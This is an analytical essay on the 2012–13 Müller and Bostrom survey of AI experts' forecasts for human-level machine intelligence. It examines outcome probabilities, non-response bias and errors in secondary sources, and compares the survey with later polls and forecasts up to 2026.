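For the last question about AI, respondents again assumed that HLMI existed and divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Müller and Bostrom present the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", but the question mentions only HLMI. Someone who expected HLMI to stay at about the human level would have had a much less dramatic future in mind. The figures in the table are means, so they aren't directly comparable with the medians above.

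| Outcome | PT-AI | AGI | EETN | TOP100 | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 17% | 28% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| Good on balance | 24% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 28% |
| Roughly neutral | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Bad on balance | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (an existential catastrophe) | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% | 18% |

The PT-AI group was the least optimistic, giving the two good outcomes a combined probability of 41%, compared with 53% in the AGI group and about 60% in each of the other two. The AGI group had the most polarised expectations, with more than half of its probability on the two extreme outcomes. It gave higher probabilities than the PT-AI group both to HLMI turning out extremely well and to it ending in catastrophe.

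Adding the two bad outcomes gives 35% for PT-AI, 36% for AGI, 19% for EETN and 21% for the TOP100. Müller and Bostrom report 31% for everyone, which their abstract rounds to "about one in three". Weighting each group by its number of responses reproduces this figure:

(43 × 35 + 72 × 36 + 26 × 19 + 29 × 21) ÷ 170 ≈ 31%

Giving the four groups equal weight would lower the overall figure to about 28%. Neither weighting is obviously right, because the groups weren't sampled from a larger population in known proportions. The difference between the groups matters more than the choice of weights. Both conference groups put the chance of a bad result at more than one in three, whereas the most cited researchers put it at about one in five.

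Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" groups, PT-AI and AGI, and "technical" ones, EETN and the TOP100. That is odd, because they say earlier in the paper that the vast majority of AGI participants do technical work. Members of both of the more worried groups had attended conferences on the theory or future of AI, where they were likely to have come across arguments about its dangers. People already worried about those dangers may also have been more likely to attend.

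Several respondents disliked having to put the future on a single scale from good to bad. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on machines that learn by trial and error, objected that people differ in what they consider good, and that the question didn't specify what to compare the outcome with. Bill Hibbard thought the main danger was that a small group would use AI to dominate everyone else, which might be excellent for some people and terrible for others.

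The comment by Davenport, who spoke in Thessaloniki, is even harder to place on the scale. He thought superior machines would likely replace humanity, which most people would presumably rate as an existential catastrophe. He called it "probably a good thing" and compared it to the step from Neanderthals to modern humans.

### Publication and errors in circulation

The results appeared in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and a short version of the paper came out in *AI Matters* the same year. The full paper followed in 2016. Müller and Bostrom also opened the poll to the public in July 2014. In *Questionnaire* (2014), they promised separate results for experts and the general public. The page where they meant to post these results now has only the reference.

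The book and the paper present the answers on impact differently. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a September 2014 discussion post about the book, the book's chart uses "renormalized median" answers, presumably medians rescaled to add up to 100%. Medians can differ greatly from means for unlikely outcomes. If nine people give catastrophe a 5% chance and a tenth gives it 90%, the median is 5% but the mean is 13.5%. The chart also shows only the TOP100 and the combined sample, so readers can't see that the PT-AI group was more pessimistic.

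AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, has spread two mistakes about the survey's dates and response rates. The TOP100 row of the table in its *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the medians for all responses. The correct TOP100 figures are 2024, 2050 and 2070. The error makes the most cited researchers look the same as the pooled sample, though their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was ten years later. The September 2014 discussion post already had the same wrong row.

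The table also gives the PT-AI group's response rate as 43%, but 43 is the number of people who responded. The rate was 49%. The overview in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), last updated in January 2024, has the correct rate but repeats the wrong dates for the TOP100.

The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in August 2025. At least one aggregator then presented it as a new study, although the last group had received its questionnaire more than twelve years earlier.

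## Did the survey capture expert opinion, and how do its answers look in 2026?

More than two thirds of the people Müller and Bostrom invited never answered. If nonrespondents held different views from respondents, the results suffer from selection bias. Müller and Bostrom worried in particular that people who thought HLMI was unlikely, or a confused idea, would be the least willing to respond.

Dreyfus, one of these people, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided, given the failure of all work in AI. He thought even drawing up the questions was a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom quoted him with his permission. In their letter to the TOP100, they had asked people to answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But they also said the results would go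 into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, whose title alone may have put off people who agreed with Dreyfus.

### Three late answers

To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100 and urged them by personal email to respond. One person from PT-AI and two from the TOP100 did. Müller and Bostrom left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased towards early dates, and EETN because they couldn't tell which members had answered.

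Müller and Bostrom published only how far the late answers were from each group's mean and median, but adding these differences back gives the dates. The two late TOP100 respondents gave, on average, 2015 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2025 for 50% and 2030 for 90%, compared with group medians of 2024, 2050 and 2070. Since nobody could choose a year before 2012, both must have put the 50% date before 2040.

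The PT-AI latecomer gave 2031 for a 10% chance of HLMI. For a 50% chance, the table's difference from the mean implies 2083, but its difference from the median implies 2103. One person can't have given both dates, so the table contains at least one mistake. The 90% dates don't match either, at 2245 and 2249. Whichever figures are right, this person expected HLMI much later than the typical PT-AI respondent, whose 50% and 90% dates were 2048 and 2080.

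Müller and Bostrom pointed out that the PT-AI latecomer's dates were later than the median but earlier than the mean. They concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later. But a few very distant dates had raised the PT-AI means, so the median is the fairer comparison, and this person's later-than-median dates are consistent with the worry. The answers from the two TOP100 latecomers are evidence against it.

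Three answers can't settle the matter. If non-respondents had held the same range of views as respondents, a single answer would still fall later than the median half the time, and two answers would both fall earlier a quarter of the time. Müller and Bostrom conceded that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. The check is also open to the non-response bias it was meant to detect, because 25 of the 28 people still didn't answer, and those who give in to a personal email may be less hostile to the survey than those who don't.

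The possible bias is large. Of the 88 people in the PT-AI group, 45 are missing from the main results. If all 45 would have ticked "never", the median for the whole group would be "never", whatever the other 43 said. That assumption is extreme, and some of the 45 had come only for the workshop on the Web. In the AGI group, 39 of 111 are missing, and even under the same assumption the median for a 50% chance would still be a year that someone in the group chose. But the AGI group's members also had the most obvious reason to expect HLMI early.

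### Did they ask the wrong experts?

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled a more select group in March 2016. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his single question to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field, and 80 of them answered. He quoted a definition of superintelligence from Bostrom's book and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the results:

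- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni published them under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni hadn't asked about a threat. They pointed out that Bostrom had, and that more than half of the TOP100 respondents had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more. Etzioni had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll but was still worried. He and Dafoe compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

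They also claimed that the two sets of results were entirely consistent. This is about right for the dates. Twenty-five years from 2016 is 2041, and the TOP100's median date for a 50% chance of even HLMI was 2050, so most of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" too. The "never" answers are harder to reconcile. A quarter of the fellows chose "never", compared with 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents for a 50% chance of HLMI and 16.5% for a 90% chance. But superintelligence is a more demanding target, and Etzioni's question didn't mention probabilities, so a fellow who thought superintelligence had a 30% chance of ever existing had no obvious answer to give.

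Dafoe and Russell quote Bostrom as saying that the survey's medians gave too little weight to late dates. Etzioni replied in November 2016 that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and he apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, ran a better test because he kept Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and their three probabilities. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he objected that only 29 of the 170 responses came from leading AI experts, and that the largest group had attended a conference on AGI and might be predisposed to expect it early. In January and February 2017, he surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. He also got 548 responses from readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, most of whom were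 probably not experts.

| Chance of HLMI | AI authors | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The latest year respondents could choose in Walsh's survey was 2100, followed by the options "after 2100" and "never", so it is safer to read the experts' 90% dates as "after 2100".

Walsh noted that Müller and Bostrom's pooled respondents, who gave 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040 for an even chance, were closest to the non-experts in his own survey. Pooling partly explains this. Walsh's AI authors gave a date for an even chance that was 21 years later than the pooled date but only 11 years later than the TOP100's. For a 90% chance, pooling explains none of the gap, because the TOP100's date (2070) was earlier than the pooled one (2075).

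The order of the questions may explain some of the rest. Before giving dates, Walsh's respondents judged which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. The AI authors chose 31 on average. Someone who has just decided that 39 occupations are safe for 20 years may be less inclined to give an early date for HLMI. But the readers filled in the same form, so the order can't explain why they expected HLMI so much sooner than the experts.

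A later survey supported Walsh's suspicion about AGI conferences. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Those at the meeting that included the annual AGI conference gave earlier dates and were more confident in them.

### Different questions, different dates

Müller and Bostrom tried to word their questions so that readers could compare the answers with earlier polls. The oldest was a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, reported in 1973 by Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer. He asked how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at "adult human level". The figures were 1 for 10 years, 17 for 20, 19 for 50 and 25 for more than 50. Müller and Bostrom give these as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people. Michie also asked about the risk of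 machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting that founded AI, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% said in more than 50 years and 41% said never. On the same day, the audience answered a question about when we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. About half said within 50 years, compared with 19% for the first question, and only 21% said never. Such a big difference within one audience suggests that the wording mattered a lot, although understanding how to do something isn't the same as doing it.

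Two smaller polls had more sympathetic respondents. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference, who gave AI an even chance of passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The 35 people Sandberg and Bostrom polled at a 2011 conference gave "human-level machine intelligence" an even chance by 2050.

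Later surveys have been much larger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Their definition of "HLMI" was much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, because it required that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was an even chance of HLMI by 2047. They asked other respondents about automating every occupation, which should be nearly the same thing, and the date for an even chance was 2116.

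They also asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and others for the probability of HLMI by a given year. Respondents put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Müller and Bostrom used only the first format, which tends to produce earlier dates.

The newest large survey with dates for human-level AI is from April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI scientists, economists and others when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median probability that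 most of the panel would agree before 2100 was 80%. If that happened, their median year was 2050, and the year given by superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 2047.

The condition makes the expert date look earlier than it is. With an 80% chance overall, an even chance overall requires a conditional probability of 62.5% (50 ÷ 80). The experts gave 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%, which would put the even chance in the late 2050s.

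Asking what a panel will agree on can also cause confusion. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an earlier report after a writer called titotal explained an error involving this kind of question.

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 (TOP100: 2050) |
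| Walsh, 2017 | The same | 2061 (AI authors) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2068 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
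| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than most professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |

The 2018 rows show how much the threshold matters. The same people gave a date 25 years later for 99% of tasks than for 90%, and they gave 2028 for half of all tasks. Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" could mean something close to any of these thresholds.

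Answers to a repeated question are therefore better evidence of whether experts have changed their minds than the sequence 2040, 2061, 2047 and 2050. Grace and colleagues got 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the estimate barely moved for six years and then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, around the time ChatGPT came out. When asked in Müller and Bostrom's format, the 2023 respondents gave about 2040 for a much harder target than the one the TOP100 had put at 2050. The two surveys combined their answers differently, but the earlier date probably reflects a real change of opinion.

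Surveys of researchers put human-level AI 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. These figures don't fit well with the claim, sometimes made by sceptics, that it is always about 20 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls this pattern "moving horizon" bias and puts the usual distance at 15 to 25 years, but warns that the finding rests on limited data.

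Later answers about what would happen after HLMI look closer to the TOP100's than to the pooled ones. Grace and colleagues found a median probability of 60% that machines vastly better than people at all professions would follow within 30 years. On a similar question, the TOP100 had said 50% and the pooled figure was 75%. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% in 2023, close to the TOP100's 8% and half the pooled 18%. The close match is partly luck, because the mean had been 14% in 2022.

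The 2023 survey had a response rate of only 15%, lower than the TOP100's 29%. But the researchers paid respondents, told invitees little about the subject in advance, and found no sign of a large bias in their checks. Their low response rate is therefore less worrying than Müller and Bostrom's higher one.

### What did they think would lead to HLMI?

The answers to the survey's opening question, on research approaches, can already be compared with events. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked. Cognitive science was the most popular, at 47.9%. Integrated cognitive architectures, which combine memory, reasoning and other faculties in one designed system, got 42.0%, as did algorithms revealed by neuroscience. Artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%) followed.

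The most capable systems of 2026 come mainly from those last three. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of recent progress: pretraining (training a neural network on huge amounts of data), reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. Reinforcement learning wasn't among the survey's options. Most respondents missed neural networks, though nearly two in five chose them. HLMI may still turn out to need something from cognitive science, so the ranking isn't yet definitely wrong.

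The groups differed most on whole brain emulation (copying a brain into a computer), which Sandberg had discussed in Thessaloniki. In the AGI group 46% chose it, but nobody in the TOP100 did, and so far the TOP100 look right. Embodied systems got 34.9%, and the people who chose them didn't expect HLMI any later than the rest did.

One result casts doubt on how carefully people answered. About 30 respondents (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. So at least 23 people either skipped the date question or named a year for HLMI despite saying that no method would contribute to it. Perhaps some of them took the "no method" option to mean that no single method would be enough.

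### The dates, seen from December 2026

All four groups' median years for a 10% chance of HLMI have passed, the last in 2024. Machines still can't do most professions, especially those that involve physical work. This is very weak evidence against the respondents, because something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Someone who gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2024 thought its absence 90% likely, while a sceptic who gave it a 1% chance thought its absence 99% likely, so its absence favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1.

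The dates for a 50% chance are still 14 to 24 years away. Someone whose dates matched the pooled medians (10% by 2022 and 50% by 2040) would have given HLMI roughly a 19% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, if the probability rose evenly between those years. Knowing only that HLMI hadn't arrived, that person should now lower the 2040 figure from 50% to about 38%, which is (50 − 19) ÷ (100 − 19).

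Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests that their designers expected to challenge AI for years but that models now master within months. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, twice the figure at the start of the survey.

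According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated the progress of the past 18 months most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, slightly. But *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that forecasters in the group's 2025 survey were about right on benchmark scores. Their median date for HLMI, defined this time as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, was 2030.

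In November 2026, members of the same group brought their forecasts forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping with the research. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both. It wouldn't count as HLMI because it covers only one profession, but Good thought this kind of machine would quickly build better ones.

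Well-informed people therefore still disagree by decades, as they did in 2012. If the AI Futures Project is right, the most accurate forecasts in the survey may be those of the two TOP100 researchers who answered only under pressure. But HLMI in 2029 wouldn't refute the other forecasts. The pooled medians imply about a one in four chance of HLMI by then, and the typical respondent gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between 2022 and 2075. That range is probably too wide to serve as a prediction, but Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions rather than obtain well-founded predictions.
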